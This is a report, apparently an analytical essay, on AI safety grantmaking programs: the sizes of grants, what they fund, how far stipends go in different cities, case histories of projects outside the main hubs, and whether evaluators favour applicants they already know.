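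| BlueDot Incubator Week | Not stated | A pitch | Not stated | Five days in San Francisco |
| grantmaking.ai's 2026 round | Time not stated; applicants could paste in earlier applications | Public endorsements | Most of the application, then quarterly updates | None |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | One to three pages and a CV | A call is possible | Not stated | None |

The engineer in Lima wants $30,000 for six months of research, which is too much for a Rapid Grant. A Career Transition Grant would fit, but the engineer would have to leave any job and show some relevant work first. On grantmaking.ai the engineer could have applied without a reference, but an employer might have seen the public application and learned of the plan to leave. GTR requires neither a public application nor a trip, but its proposal takes longer to write than BlueDot's form.

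An engineer with no relevant work would have a weak case in most of these programs, even where the application form is short. grantmaking.ai judged career-change applications by what applicants had already done, and BlueDot looks for signs that applicants are already moving into the field. The engineer's easiest first step is probably a project course, or a BlueDot grant of a few hundred dollars to run one experiment.

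## How large are the grants, and what do they pay for?

About half of the grants Manifund's regrantors made in the 2025 program were for $5,000 or less. Half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations were for more than $240,000. Most other programs fall between these two.

The averages below are totals divided by the number of grants, and the medians come from the funders' lists. BlueDot Impact publishes running totals for its four programs, and Manifund publishes totals for grantmaking.ai and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. The Lightspeed figures come from a list published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023). A dash means the figure can't be calculated from totals alone.

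| Program | Period | Grants | Average | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | 2024 to November 2026 | 1,359 | $3,200 | — | Up to $20,000 |
| Manifund regrants | April 2025 to June 2026 | 146 | $13,600 | $6,500 | $50 to $200,000 |
| Manifund regrants, added up by project | April 2025 to June 2026 | 88 projects | $22,500 | $7,500 | $400 to $365,000 |
| grantmaking.ai | Summer 2026 | 33 | $30,300 | — | $5,000 to $50,000 offered |
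| Long-Term Future Fund | January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $37,200 | $18,000 | $745 to $401,537 |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | May to November 2026 | 84 | $63,000 | — | Generally $20,000 to $200,000 |
| BlueDot Media Grants | 2026 | 11 | $73,000 | — | $20,000 to $200,000 offered |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | 2026 | 19 | $79,000 | — | $20,000 to $200,000 offered |
| Speculation grants | 2025 | 82 | $93,600 | $40,000 | $10,000 to $520,000 |
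| Lightspeed Grants | 2023 | 95 | $101,000 | $54,900 | $1,000 to $493,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, full round | 2025 | 88 | $390,000 | $240,000 | $16,000 to $2.04 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | 2026 | 115 | $549,000 | — | — |

The Long-Term Future Fund's median and range cover the 261 grants it listed with amounts. Another 52 recipients asked to stay out of the public report. Their grants averaged about $27,000, so including them probably wouldn't change the median much. The speculation grants include only those to organizations the fund later recommended in the full round.

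The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants are larger mainly because it usually supports a whole organization, while most of the other programs pay for one person or one project. Still, 30 of its 88 grants in 2025 were for $150,000 or less.

### Why the averages are so much higher than the medians

A few large grants raise the average grant from Manifund's regrantors well above the median, which is the size of the middle grant. Ten grants of $50,000 or more made up 7 percent of the grants but 43 percent of the money. Without them, the average would fall from $13,600 to about $8,400, and the median only from $6,500 to about $5,000. The median is more useful to an applicant deciding how much to ask for, while the average is more useful to a donor who wants to know how many grants $1 million would pay for.

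The average grant can also be a size that few recipients get. BlueDot's grants averaged about $7,200 on November 1, and adding the Seed and Media Grants raises the late November average to about $8,100. But the higher figure combines 1,359 Rapid Grants with 114 larger grants that average $67,000.

Manifund's figures depend on whether one counts grants or projects, because 30 of the 88 projects received more than one grant. Several regrantors can support the same project, and a regrantor can add money later. For example, AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of what AI can do, got seven grants of $5,000 to $32,000 from four regrantors between June and December 2025. Together they added up to $97,000, which could pay for a good part of a small team's year.

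Even the project totals leave out money from other donors. Manifund lists $115,000 in regrants to Apart Research, which runs research events and mentoring for newcomers in many countries, but Apart's appeal raised $135,000 in total.

### What the money pays for

The smallest grants often pay for travel. Ryan Kidd gave $502 to help a researcher from China attend ControlConf, a conference on AI control, and $600 to top up someone's budget for presenting a poster in Tokyo. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund paid $1,600 for one person to attend a conference and meet people in a city with a large effective altruism community, many of whom someone in Berkeley could meet without a grant.

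Grants also commonly pay for computing. Most of BlueDot's early grants paid for computing power or API credits (prepaid access to commercial AI models), which recipients used to test models, train small ones and repeat published safety experiments. Training larger models costs more. The Long-Term Future Fund paid $11,300 in computing costs for one person to fine-tune language models for an interpretability challenge.

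Funders differ on whether they pay for equipment. BlueDot Impact's original rules excluded laptops and phones, which it expected people to own already, but it would consider paying for a good microphone for a YouTube channel about AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund gave a PhD student $2,500 for a new computer.

Many of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants were stipends, which cover someone's living costs while they study or do research. These stipends covered periods ranging from a few weeks of part-time work to two years. The fund also paid course fees, such as $4,785 for a Stanford program in AI. BlueDot's Rapid Grants now cover living costs too, so applicants can reasonably ask for funding for a few weeks of full-time work.

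Grants for events vary widely in size. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $2,100 towards a student forecasting tournament in Boston and $110,000 for a four-day summer school in Prague. The summer school was for 150 people, so the grant came to about $730 per person.

Some grants pay the first salary in a new organization. One person received $26,800 to spend three to four months helping set up an AI governance division at a US think tank. Jessica Rumbelow received $195,000 for the first year of Leap Laboratories, which studies how AI models work internally. This exceeds the report's limit for a small grant, but it shows what starting a research organization can cost.

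Bridge funding keeps people working between two larger sources of money. The Long-Term Future Fund paid $12,000 for someone's living expenses during a two-month wait to join a think tank. Three Manifund regrantors gave $18,000 to TransformerLens, a software tool for interpretability research. Bridge grants can also be larger, such as Joel Becker's $150,000 grant to Lyptus Research in Sydney.

### How long $25,000 lasts

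The Long-Term Future Fund made several grants of about $25,000 that paid for very different amounts of working time. One person received $25,000 to spend three months exploring biosecurity projects after a PhD. Another received $25,383 for six months of alignment research, and a third received $25,000 to spend a year moving into technical alignment work.

Part of the difference comes from where people live. Bergal and colleagues say the fund often aimed to pay about 70 percent of what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry in the same place. The fund's list gives locations for only a few recipients. Among the stipends from April 2023, a researcher who also planned to start a study group in Buenos Aires received $6,000 for six months, or $1,000 a month, and a researcher spending four months at the London extension of MATS received $32,000, or $8,000 a month.

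The list doesn't identify a comparable stipend in the Bay Area, so the figure there is based on an assumed salary. If an engineer in San Francisco could earn $200,000 a year, 70% of that would be $140,000, or about $11,700 a month.

| | Buenos Aires | London | Bay Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly stipend | $1,000 | $8,000 | $11,700 |
| How long $25,000 lasts | 25 months | About 3 months | About 2 months |
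| Stipend for six months | $6,000 | $48,000 | $70,000 |
| Six months with $6,000 of other costs | $12,000 | $54,000 | $76,000 |

The twelvefold difference between Buenos Aires and the Bay Area is probably too large, because it compares stipends rather than living costs. A Bay Area researcher who shared a house and lived on $4,000 a month could make $25,000 last about six months. The person in Buenos Aires may have had savings or other income, and was probably less experienced than some of the people the fund paid much more. Both actual stipends are also more than three years old. But even at $3,000 a month, $25,000 would last eight months in Buenos Aires.

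A stipend also has to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration, which an employer would normally pay for. Oliver Habryka thought self-employed people should get 20 to 40 percent more than employees for this reason. By that reckoning, the $140,000 stipend is roughly equivalent to a salary of $100,000 to $117,000.

Living somewhere cheap doesn't always make an applicant's funding last longer. Under the 70 percent rule, the fund would usually have offered a smaller grant for the same six months, so most of the saving went to the fund. The fund was also more likely to reduce a request that seemed too high than to increase one that seemed too low, so an applicant in a cheap city who asked for very little would probably have received only that amount.

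The engineer in Lima who wants $30,000 for six months is asking for $5,000 a month, five times the Buenos Aires stipend. A funder that bases grants on local pay might offer less, unless the engineer already earns a high salary working remotely for a foreign company. In that case, it would help to mention that salary in the application.

### What costs the same everywhere

Computing power, API credits and conference tickets cost about the same in Lima as in London. The last row of the runway table adds $6,000 for such things over six months: $1,500 for computing, $2,500 for a computer and $2,000 for one conference trip. The computing figure is what Joshua Clymer received for his first safety project, and the trip figure is about what Kidd gave one researcher for travel to a workshop at ICML, a large machine learning conference.

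These costs double the budget in Buenos Aires but add only 13 percent in London and 9 percent in the Bay Area. A funder that looks only at local salaries may give a researcher in a cheap city enough to live on but not enough to run the experiments. A grant of a few hundred dollars for API credits can also matter more there, since $500 is two weeks of the Buenos Aires stipend but about two days of the London one.

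Travel can cost more for people outside the hubs because they usually have further to go and may need to travel more often. Many also need visas. A German researcher can normally attend a workshop in Berkeley without one, while a Kenyan researcher has to pay for an application, attend an interview and risk a refusal after buying the conference ticket. The funders' lists rarely show visa costs separately, so it's hard to say how much grant money pays for them.

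BlueDot Impact pays each Rapid Grant as a lump sum and warns that transfer fees and currency exchange may reduce the amount received. A $40 bank fee would take 10 percent of a $400 grant for API credits, but only 0.2 percent of a $20,000 grant. Applicants who know about such fees in advance can include them in the budget.

### From a first grant to a small team

A first grant of $5,000 to $50,000 can pay one person for a while, but a team spends it quickly. The four researchers who wanted to extend a method for detecting dishonesty in AI systems received $167,480 from the Long-Term Future Fund for six months, or about $28,000 a month for all four. At that rate, the largest Rapid Grant would last three weeks, and the most that grantmaking.ai offered would last less than two months.

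The amount depends on location here too. Four people on the Buenos Aires stipend of $1,000 a month would cost $48,000 a year, which a single small grant could cover. But it would be hard to keep experienced staff at that rate, especially if they could work remotely for a foreign employer. At $3,000 a month each, the team would need $144,000 a year before paying for computing and travel.

Several programs offer amounts between $50,000 and $500,000, and they suit different projects:

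- BlueDot's Seed Grants average $79,000, which would support the four researchers for less than three months.
- One grant of $150,000, the usual maximum at the Transformative AI Fund, would use about 15 percent of the money the fund started with.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made 28 grants through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, averaging $99,000. It has no application form, but Manifund suggests posting a public proposal that the fund might see.
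- Lightcone Commons can combine money from several funders, as it did for Manifold's $275,000.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund made 28 recommendations of $150,000 to $350,000 in 2025, and it is the program with the longest public record of making grants of this size.
- Project Tailwind, Coefficient's program for founders, offers $200,000 to $2 million at its earliest stage. It rejects submissions that seem to be written by AI.
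- Halcyon Futures, which helps people start organizations, offers nonprofits up to $3 million. The only way to apply is by email.

Research groups may have other options. The UK AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grants of its Alignment Project, which has £27 million for alignment research. Those grants would average £450,000 if they used the whole fund. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports new technologies, offered grants of typically $30,000 to $100,000 in a call that closed on October 31, 2026. It strongly preferred applicants who would work in person at its San Francisco or Berlin offices.

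A growing project can therefore find programs that offer the right amount, but there are far fewer grants of this size. BlueDot has made about 70 Rapid Grants for every Seed Grant. That ratio isn't a success rate, because the Seed Grants are newer and most people with a Rapid Grant probably don't want to start an organization. Still, if 5 percent of the Rapid Grants led to a project that needed a small team, there would be 68 such projects, more than three times the number of Seed Grants so far.

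The median speculation grant of $40,000 would pay the four researchers for only about six weeks, but applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round waited more than five months for its recommendations. The researchers would need several months of cash reserves or other bridge funding to stay together.

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges, which it pays only as a recipient raises money elsewhere. The fund says these made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million it recommended, or 28 percent. Organizations could improve their evaluations by choosing to receive part of their money this way. The fund wanted to encourage other donors and make organizations less dependent on it. Groups that already have supporters can benefit from this, but a young group in a city with no AI safety donors may struggle to claim the money.

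A team can also fund itself by combining small grants, as AI Digest did. A group might get $15,000 from one regrantor, $10,000 from another and a Rapid Grant for computing. Each grant can come with its own proposal, reports and restrictions, and the group can't promise anyone a year's salary until enough of the money has arrived.

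## What have projects outside the hubs received, and what became of them?

Projects that clearly work outside the hubs received about 12 percent of the money Manifund's regrantors gave away in the 2025 program, and about 15 percent of the money Lightspeed Grants recommended in 2023. The true shares could be much higher, because at least half the money in each program went to recipients whose location is hard to determine.

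### Counting grants by place

None of the programs seems to publish where its applicants live, so the public can't tell whether an applicant in Lima is less likely to succeed than one in London. A small share of grants outside the hubs could simply mean that few people there apply. If a fund receives 900 applications from the hubs and 100 from elsewhere and accepts 10 percent of each group, only a tenth of its grants go outside the hubs.

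It is possible to make a rough count of recipients. Manifund lists all 146 grants from its 2025 program, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the 95 Lightspeed grants, but neither list has a column for location. The count below uses these rules:

- A recipient counts where its title, description or proposal places it.
- A well-known organization counts where it has its main office, such as Berkeley for Lightcone Infrastructure.
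- A group that works across several countries without a main office counts as remote.
- Everyone else is unclear, including nearly all individuals. Traveling to a conference in Tokyo doesn't make someone a Tokyo recipient.

| | Manifund grants | Manifund money | Lightspeed grants | Lightspeed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 22 (15%) | $648,000 (33%) | 13 (14%) | $2.48 million (26%) |
| Non-hub | 10 (7%) | $237,000 (12%) | 11 (12%) | $1.42 million (15%) |
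| Remote | 5 (3%) | $115,000 (6%) | 3 (3%) | $251,000 (3%) |
| Unclear | 109 (75%) | $983,000 (50%) | 68 (72%) | $5.47 million (57%) |

The count includes a few grants unrelated to AI safety. The Lightspeed figures are recommended amounts, and in a few cases an earlier speculation grant replaced part of the money. If we leave out recipients whose location is unclear, the hubs received about 65 percent of Manifund's money and 60 percent of Lightspeed's. But those percentages mostly describe organizations, because individuals are much harder to locate.

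The Manifund result depends almost entirely on one group. Lyptus Research in Sydney and its founder received $223,000 of the $237,000 that went to non-hub projects. The non-hub share would fall from 12 percent to 5 percent without the group's $150,000 in bridge funding, and to less than 1 percent without any of the grants to Lyptus and its founder. The remaining $14,000 or so went to a national group in Germany, a conference in New Zealand, a local group in Los Angeles, a researcher traveling from China and an animal welfare campaign in the Asia-Pacific region.

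The hubs' share of Manifund's money also depends on one large recipient, Forethought in Oxford. Without its $365,000, that share would fall from 33 percent to 17 percent.

Lightspeed's non-hub money reached more organizations, though most of them were in Europe. Epistea in Prague and a research group it hosts received $460,500 in total. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience in Israel received $339,900, and the Safer AI project in Paris received $325,800. No recipient with a known location was in Africa, Latin America, India or East Asia, although some individuals whose locations are unclear may have been. The location of the alignment group Orthogonal, which received Lightspeed's largest grant of $493,000, is also unclear. Counting that grant as non-hub would raise the non-hub share from 15 percent to 20 percent.

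The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund don't sort their grants by country either. Some of their grants clearly went outside the hubs, such as $83,000 in 2023 for a research group at Federation University Australia, but too few cases are clear to estimate the overall percentage reliably.

### Lyptus Research in Sydney

Lyptus Research (2026) told donors in April 2026 that it was "out of money," shortly after publishing its first major study. The group grew out of work that Sean Peters did in his spare time. Peters was a software engineer who lived in the Blue Mountains outside Sydney and had spent four years at a company that grows meat from animal cells.

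METR measures what AI models can do by estimating how long tasks take human experts and then testing which of those tasks a model can complete. Peters applied this method to hacking. Joel Becker, who works at METR, asked him to post a proposal and in September 2025 gave him the full $32,000 he had requested for three months of work.

Becker explained his decision in a comment on Manifund's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. He wrote that his colleagues were more excited about Peters than about any other independent person building directly on METR's work. He thought a lack of money was limiting Peters to about a day and a half a week on it, and wanted to raise that to four days. Peters had warned in his proposal that the time difference and his semi-rural location might make it hard to keep in touch with mentors.

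A second grant of $41,000 helped pay for a study with ten professional security practitioners. Peters also explored how well AI models choose the right moment for an attack, but dropped that project before finishing it. In its final report on the first grant, Lyptus Research put the cost of the published study at about $70,000, plus $20,000 for Peters's move into the field. The two grants totaled $73,000, and he covered part of the difference himself.

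Lyptus then asked for $100,000 to support three people for two months while it registered as an Australian charity and prepared larger applications. The budget included $20,000 in back pay for Peters. Becker again gave the full amount, but he guessed that the newest models could already complete all the tasks in the study, and he wanted much harder ones.

Becker also thought Peters was asking for too little. He wasn't ready to support a $500,000 request, but thought the discussion should start around there so that Lyptus wouldn't waste time on repeated fundraising. Peters responded within a day with two six-month plans, one for $300,000 and one for $600,000. Becker gave Lyptus the last $50,000 in his budget and contacted other funders.

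No later funder seems to have announced a grant by early December. Excluding the back pay, the original budget was $40,000 a month, so $150,000 would have lasted a little over three months, until about July. Lyptus has presumably found other money, spent less than it planned, or stopped paying some of its staff.

Another regrantor, Ryan Kidd, fully funded AI Safety ANZ's request for bridge money to keep the Sydney AI Safety Hub's office for two months. In his comment on Manifund, he worried that the city might not have enough strong researchers or new organizations to fill the office. But he regularly saw talented people coming from Australia, the request was fairly small, and the group needed the money urgently.

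### A national group in Germany

Safe AI Germany started with much less money. Jessica Pu Wang, who had worked at Epoch AI, founded it in January 2026 and paid its costs herself. She wanted to connect Germany's scattered local groups and help engineers and students move into AI safety.

Wang's Manifund proposal originally had a funding minimum of $50,000. Austin Chen lowered it to $5,000 at her request and gave $5,000 from his regranting budget. He hadn't spoken with her. In his comment to Safe AI Germany, he explained that he gave because her record seemed solid, he knew a couple of the people involved, and an unusually wide range of people had written in support. Several of these supporters ran local groups in Germany or had organized AI safety courses there.

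The group had already done a lot with volunteers. Safe AI Germany (2026) reported nearly 300 registrations for its launch event and 69 applications to mentor projects in its research program, which had room for 22. It was also helping people set up local groups in Frankfurt, Bonn and Nuremberg.

Wang was the only full-time worker for the first six months, but a second person had joined her by the fall. BlueDot Impact and the Global Technology Risk Foundation, the Berlin foundation behind the GTR AI Safety Fund, agreed to support the group's next large event. Safe AI Germany's *2026 European Frontier AI Safety Day* (2026) describes a meeting of about 230 researchers and policy experts that the Foresight Institute co-hosted. So the group had found other funders within a year of starting, though it was still seeking money on Manifund in November.

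The $5,000 can't have paid for most of this. Marcel Steimke, the director of Effective Altruism Switzerland and an adviser to the group, thought the Manifund appeal was meant to let the team show other funders what it could do. The appeal may have done that, but Wang had launched the group and attracted most of its first applicants before the grant arrived.

AI Safety Aachen, a smaller German group, has also lasted. It received $3,000 from Lightspeed in 2023, and in early 2026 it took part in a weekend for local organizers with Wang's group. Its founder has also had a community-building grant from Open Philanthropy. Few other groups outside the hubs that received very small Lightspeed grants are easy to follow for more than two years.

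### Apart Research's appeal for $954,800

Apart Research is a remote organization known for its weekend research hackathons. In spring 2025, it announced that its funding would end in June and asked for $954,800 to cover the next 12 months.

Apart Research (2025) said it could continue until the end of the year with $477,400. It needed at least $238,700 to keep its research and events going for three months. With $120,000, it could continue some of its work but would have to cut staff and all its programs.

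The appeal raised $135,000 on Manifund, or 14 percent of the goal. Richard Ngo gave $100,000 of this. He thought that hands-on experiments were probably the best way to introduce people to AI safety and that Apart had organized them very well. Gavin Leech, who gave $5,000, liked Apart's results and noted that several similar organizations also struggled to get money from institutions.

Apart was changing its leadership at the same time. According to Apart Research, its chief executive, Esben Kran, became chairman and stayed on as interim chief executive while he looked for a successor. He was also building a for-profit company, Seldon, so some donors may have wondered who would run Apart in a year.

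Apart Research estimated that it had raised too little to keep its programs going, but in November 2025 it had about four full-time staff and had run five hackathons since June. The latest, organized with BlueDot, had more than 1,000 participants. A paper from one of Apart's teams had been accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and another team had won £60,000 from the UK AI Security Institute.

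Apart doesn't say who paid for those months. Either other money arrived in time, or Apart could manage on less than it had expected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Open Philanthropy had given it about $680,000 in the year before the appeal, and one of them may have given again. Partners also pay Apart to run events on subjects they choose. In November it was asking for more, including $12,500 for each new hackathon and $80,000 to $100,000 for each of three new employees.

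Timaeus found larger funders much faster. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, wrote that Manifund's regrantors "weren't their bigger funders, but they were first." In the second half of 2023, the same year as the regrants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $426,000 for Timaeus and Lightspeed recommended $29,400, together about three times what the four regrantors had given. It's unclear where Timaeus was mainly working at the time, so its success is weak evidence about how groups outside the hubs fare.

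### Projects that raised little on Manifund and went ahead anyway

A project's total on Manifund can understate its funding. Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund* category page lists a talent program in South Africa as complete with $656 raised, but the program, a seven-day camp, had most of its money before the appeal.

Condor Camp, which introduces university students to AI safety, had run three camps in Brazil before holding one in South Africa in November 2024. It expected the South African camp to cost about $70,000, of which its parent organization, the Condor Initiative, had promised $50,000. The camp had 24 participants and cost $61,004, about $2,500 per person. After one of the original team left, the organizers worked more closely with their South African partners than planned.

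Participants later founded the first AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. A third of them applied for entry-level positions, and two people (8 percent) reached the later stages. The camp also asked students what might keep them out of the field. After the camp, fewer worried about lacking knowledge, but the number who worried about funding rose from five to ten, perhaps because they had learned how few paid positions there were.

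AI Safety South Africa had a similar experience with a three-month research fellowship in Cape Town from January to April 2026. More than 1,000 people applied. Each fellow cost about $20,500, and according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025), the organizers had enough money for six fellows and wanted 12 to 15. They argued that Cape Town was cheaper than the British and American hubs and easier for some researchers with visa problems to enter.

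The donation record in Manifund's *Leo Hyams* shows that the appeal raised $2,530, about an eighth of the cost of one fellow. Larger funders paid for most of the program. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $30,000, and the Cooperative AI Foundation pledged $100,000. The organization itself had received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy and $134,000 from the UK AI Security Institute. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* confirms that the fellowship took place, and Hyams, its organizer, has published the fellows' research posters.

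The founders of the Equiano Project, which had no such funder, asked for $120,000 in 2023 to start an AI safety lab in Africa and raised $2,450. Three regrantors replied when Jonas Kgomo, one of the founders, contacted them. In the comments on the project's proposal, *AI Alignment Research Lab for Africa*, Becker wrote that he wasn't in a good position to judge an AI lab, and Gavriel Kleinwaks wrote that she was focusing on biosecurity. Anton Makiievskyi liked the idea of training African researchers but suspected that scholarships or targeted outreach would be more effective than a lab.

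The lab started anyway, without paid researchers. It later reported running a fellowship, publishing peer-reviewed papers and training United Nations diplomats for negotiations on digital policy. It also worked on African languages and on AI's economic effects, which many AI safety funders would consider outside their scope. Kgomo asked for money to pay the researchers, who were all still volunteers.

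### Who pays in Africa, Latin America and Asia

In the best-documented cases from Africa and Latin America, the largest sums came from Open Philanthropy, a big foundation. It gave $294,000 to Cecil Abungu for a research fellowship for students and recent graduates across English-speaking Africa. The grant appears to have supported the ILINA Program in Kenya, which Abungu leads. ILINA Program (2024) described a summer seminar followed by a three-month fellowship, on subjects including catastrophic risks from AI.

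ILINA had already received support from a large funder when it turned to Manifund in 2026 to help extend its program. It asked for money to cover travel and to pay each junior fellow $12,000, which would bring its stipends closer to those of similar programs elsewhere. Manifund approved the project in about August, according to the comments on ILINA Program's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, and the project was still open to donors in November.

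Similarly, in Brazil, Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp Summer Program for Brazilian Students 2024* (2024) records a grant of $652,465, which followed an earlier one in 2023. Two of the camps' students wrote a handbook on interpretability and started a class on the subject at a university in Rio de Janeiro.

Together with the $117,000 for AI Safety South Africa, these Open Philanthropy grants come to $1.06 million, more than four times what Manifund's regrantors gave to all identifiable non-hub projects in the 2025 program. So large funders do fund some projects in these regions, at least when a project trains many people and is big enough to evaluate.

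The smaller appeals on Manifund had mixed results. AI Safety Asia's *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026* met its funding goal, while AI Safety India's *Fundamentals of Safe AI*, a free ten-week online course, raised nothing. AI Safety Nigeria's *Learn & Launch* asked for $2,500 to run monthly training and mentoring.

| Project | What the money was for | Raised on Manifund |
|---|---|---|
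| AI Safety Asia | A meeting on AI crises at a summit in India | $100,000 |
| AI safety office in Serbia | Free or cheap desks for researchers | $10,500 |
| New Zealand's first AI safety conference | Travel for 16 academics and policy experts | About $5,000 |
| AI Safety Nigeria | Monthly training and mentoring | $0 by early January 2026, four weeks before the deadline |
| AI Safety India | An online course | $0 |
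| Student group in Chile | A shared workspace at a university | $0 |

None of AI Safety Asia's $100,000 appears in the list of regrants, so it must have come from other donors on the site. AI Safety Nigeria isn't on the list either, so a record of running events evidently didn't guarantee even a very small grant. The group had run its first session in December 2025 without outside money. Its founder and volunteers had also organized what they describe as the country's first AI safety summit, where the head of the national technology agency gave the main speech.

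Some places may have few applicants because AI safety is less familiar there. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey of the region, notes that most public discussion of AI there concerns bias, jobs, surveillance and the use of people's data. Funders that want work on catastrophic risk would then have fewer projects to choose from, however well they treat applicants.

### Failures that leave no record

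These histories all cover projects that left enough records to trace. A group that closes usually stops updating its website, and its founders have little reason to publish what went wrong. Groups that survive keep writing about themselves, partly because they need more money. Apart's list of achievements, for example, comes from an appeal to donors.

Funders' records don't fill this gap. Lightspeed rejected about 500 applications, and there seems to be no public list of them. For 68 of the 95 successful applicants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table gives no purpose for the grant, only a reference to a later Lightspeed announcement. One of these is the European Network for AI Safety, which received $55,000. Its former director, Gergő Gáspár, now runs Effective Altruism UK and advises Safe AI Germany, so at least one person from the network is still working in the field.

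Manifund is more open because unsuccessful proposals often stay on its site. On the category page that lists the South African camp, 11 of the 20 projects had raised nothing. The page doesn't show whether those applicants gave up, worked without pay or found money elsewhere. If the camp's organizers hadn't posted a final report, it would have been easy to count the camp as a failure.

Survival after a grant is also weak evidence that the grant was necessary. Suppose ten groups each receive $20,000 and six are still working two years later. If five of ten similar groups without grants also survive, the money probably kept about one group going, but if none do, it probably kept all six going. The grant lists cover only the funded groups, and even their survival rate is hard to establish.

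The comparison has to be between similar groups, because funders choose applicants who already look likely to succeed. Colleagues of Becker's recommended Peters before he received any money, and Wang had a team of volunteers. Both might have continued in some form without Manifund, though Peters would probably have had to keep his job and publish much more slowly.

Condor Camp tried to estimate its effect by asking participants in its latest Brazilian camp whether they would have achieved similar results without it. Of those who answered, 82 percent thought this unlikely or very unlikely. But people tend to be generous about a free camp they enjoyed, and they can't be sure what they would have done otherwise. Thirty percent of former participants didn't reply to the camp's later follow-up surveys, and they may well have been the ones who had lost interest.

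A project can also do useful work and then end. The Cape Town fellowship was supposed to last three months, and a conference lasts a day or two. It makes more sense to judge these projects by what their participants did afterwards than by whether the organization still exists. Lyptus is harder to judge. If it has closed since the summer, other researchers can still use its study of hacking, but the three-person team that Becker wanted to keep together in Sydney is gone.

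## Do decisions favor people already connected to the hubs?

People who know the evaluators have an advantage in most small-grant programs, but nobody has shown that funders prefer them over equally good strangers. Only 12 to 15 percent of the money from Manifund's 2025 regrants and Lightspeed Grants went to projects clearly outside the hubs. The share could be low because few people outside the hubs apply, because funders know less about those who do, or because funders favor people they know over equally good applicants they don't.

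These explanations need different responses. Advertising helps if few people apply, better evidence helps if funders can't judge strangers, and conflict-of-interest rules help if funders favor their friends. But one cause can also worsen another. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, the economist Danielle Li told Love that researchers who expect a funder to be biased may put less effort into applying. An engineer in Lima who has only ever seen Berkeley groups win grants might not apply at all, so a small number of applications doesn't prove that a program treats people equally.

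Being connected is also different from living in a hub. Someone in Lima who has been through MATS may know several evaluators, while a newcomer to London may know none. Most of the available evidence is about connections rather than location.

### How poor information can produce a tenfold gap

Suppose a funder knows 500 of its applicants and has never heard of another 500. True quality in both groups follows the same bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the funding bar is 1. With perfect information, the funder would support the best 16 percent of each group.

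In practice the funder gets only an impression, which is the applicant's true quality plus a random error. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for applicants the funder knows and 2 for strangers. A sensible funder trusts a less precise impression less and assumes the applicant is probably closer to average. To get the best estimate of quality, the funder adds 1 to the square of the error's standard deviation and divides the impression by the result, which is 1.25 for known applicants and 5 for strangers. For the estimate to exceed 1, a known applicant therefore needs an impression above 1.25 and a stranger needs one above 5.

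About 13 percent of the applicants the funder knows clear the bar, compared with 1.3 percent of strangers. The funder therefore supports 66 people it knows and 6 it doesn't, even though it prefers neither group. A funder with equally good information on both groups would have to set the bar for strangers at 2 instead of 1 to produce the same gap through preference alone.

Taking every impression at face value wouldn't solve this. The funder would support 33 percent of the strangers, but those it supported would have an average quality of about 0.5, only half the bar.

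The gap also grows as the bar rises:

| Funding bar | Known applicants funded | Strangers funded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 13% |
| 1.0 | 13% | 1.3% |
| 1.5 | 4.7% | 0.04% |

If real funders behave at all like this, the Long-Term Future Fund's higher bars in 2022 and 2023 were probably hardest on applicants its managers didn't know.

A small trial grant narrows the gap by giving the funder a second impression. Suppose a funder considers 1,000 strangers, gives $2,000 each to the 200 who make the best first impression, and can judge the resulting work with an error of 1. The trials would cost $400,000 and raise the number of full grants from 13 to about 55. That is roughly $9,500 in trial money for each additional project, which is a lot to spend before making a $20,000 grant but reasonable before a $150,000 one. The trials also pay for some useful work.

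A funder looking for rare, very large successes should treat uncertainty differently. Suppose only projects with a true quality above 2 matter much, and the funder estimates a quality of 1 for both an applicant it knows and a stranger. The known applicant has a 1.3 percent chance of exceeding 2, while the stranger has a 13 percent chance because the funder's estimate of the stranger could be much further off. If the funder supported everyone with at least a 13 percent chance, it would fund 4.7 percent of known applicants and 1.3 percent of strangers, so the gap would be less than fourfold.

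The same stranger is also ten times as likely to be worse than average. This matters little if failure only wastes the grant, but more for work that can do harm, such as a clumsy public campaign or careless research on dangerous capabilities.

### Connections between evaluators and applicants

Several programs, including Lightspeed and Manifund, have chosen evaluators partly for their contacts. Regrantors often say they rely on colleagues. Joel Becker wrote on Manifund that his view of Lyptus Research was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues." Neel Nanda gave $19,000 to a project with both MATS and his own name in its title, so the project presumably came from his own mentoring. Regrantors also fund each other's workplaces. Three of them gave a total of $15,000 to the AI 2027 team, which includes another regrantor, Thomas Larsen.

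Lightcone Infrastructure in Berkeley was the third-largest recipient in the 2025 program, with $135,000 from four regrantors. Lauren Mangla disclosed that she worked at the AI Futures Project, which had joint projects with Lightcone, and Larsen attached a conflict-of-interest note to his grant. Marius Hobbhahn had wanted to fund individuals who study scheming, but he gave Lightcone about half of his remaining budget because he valued its event venue. Mangla and Larsen both wrote that Lightcone has trouble getting money from the usual funders. It helped Lightcone that regrantors already knew its work, though being well connected doesn't guarantee funding everywhere.

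The same few people also judge for several programs. Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he has taken part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times and will evaluate for Lightcone Commons.

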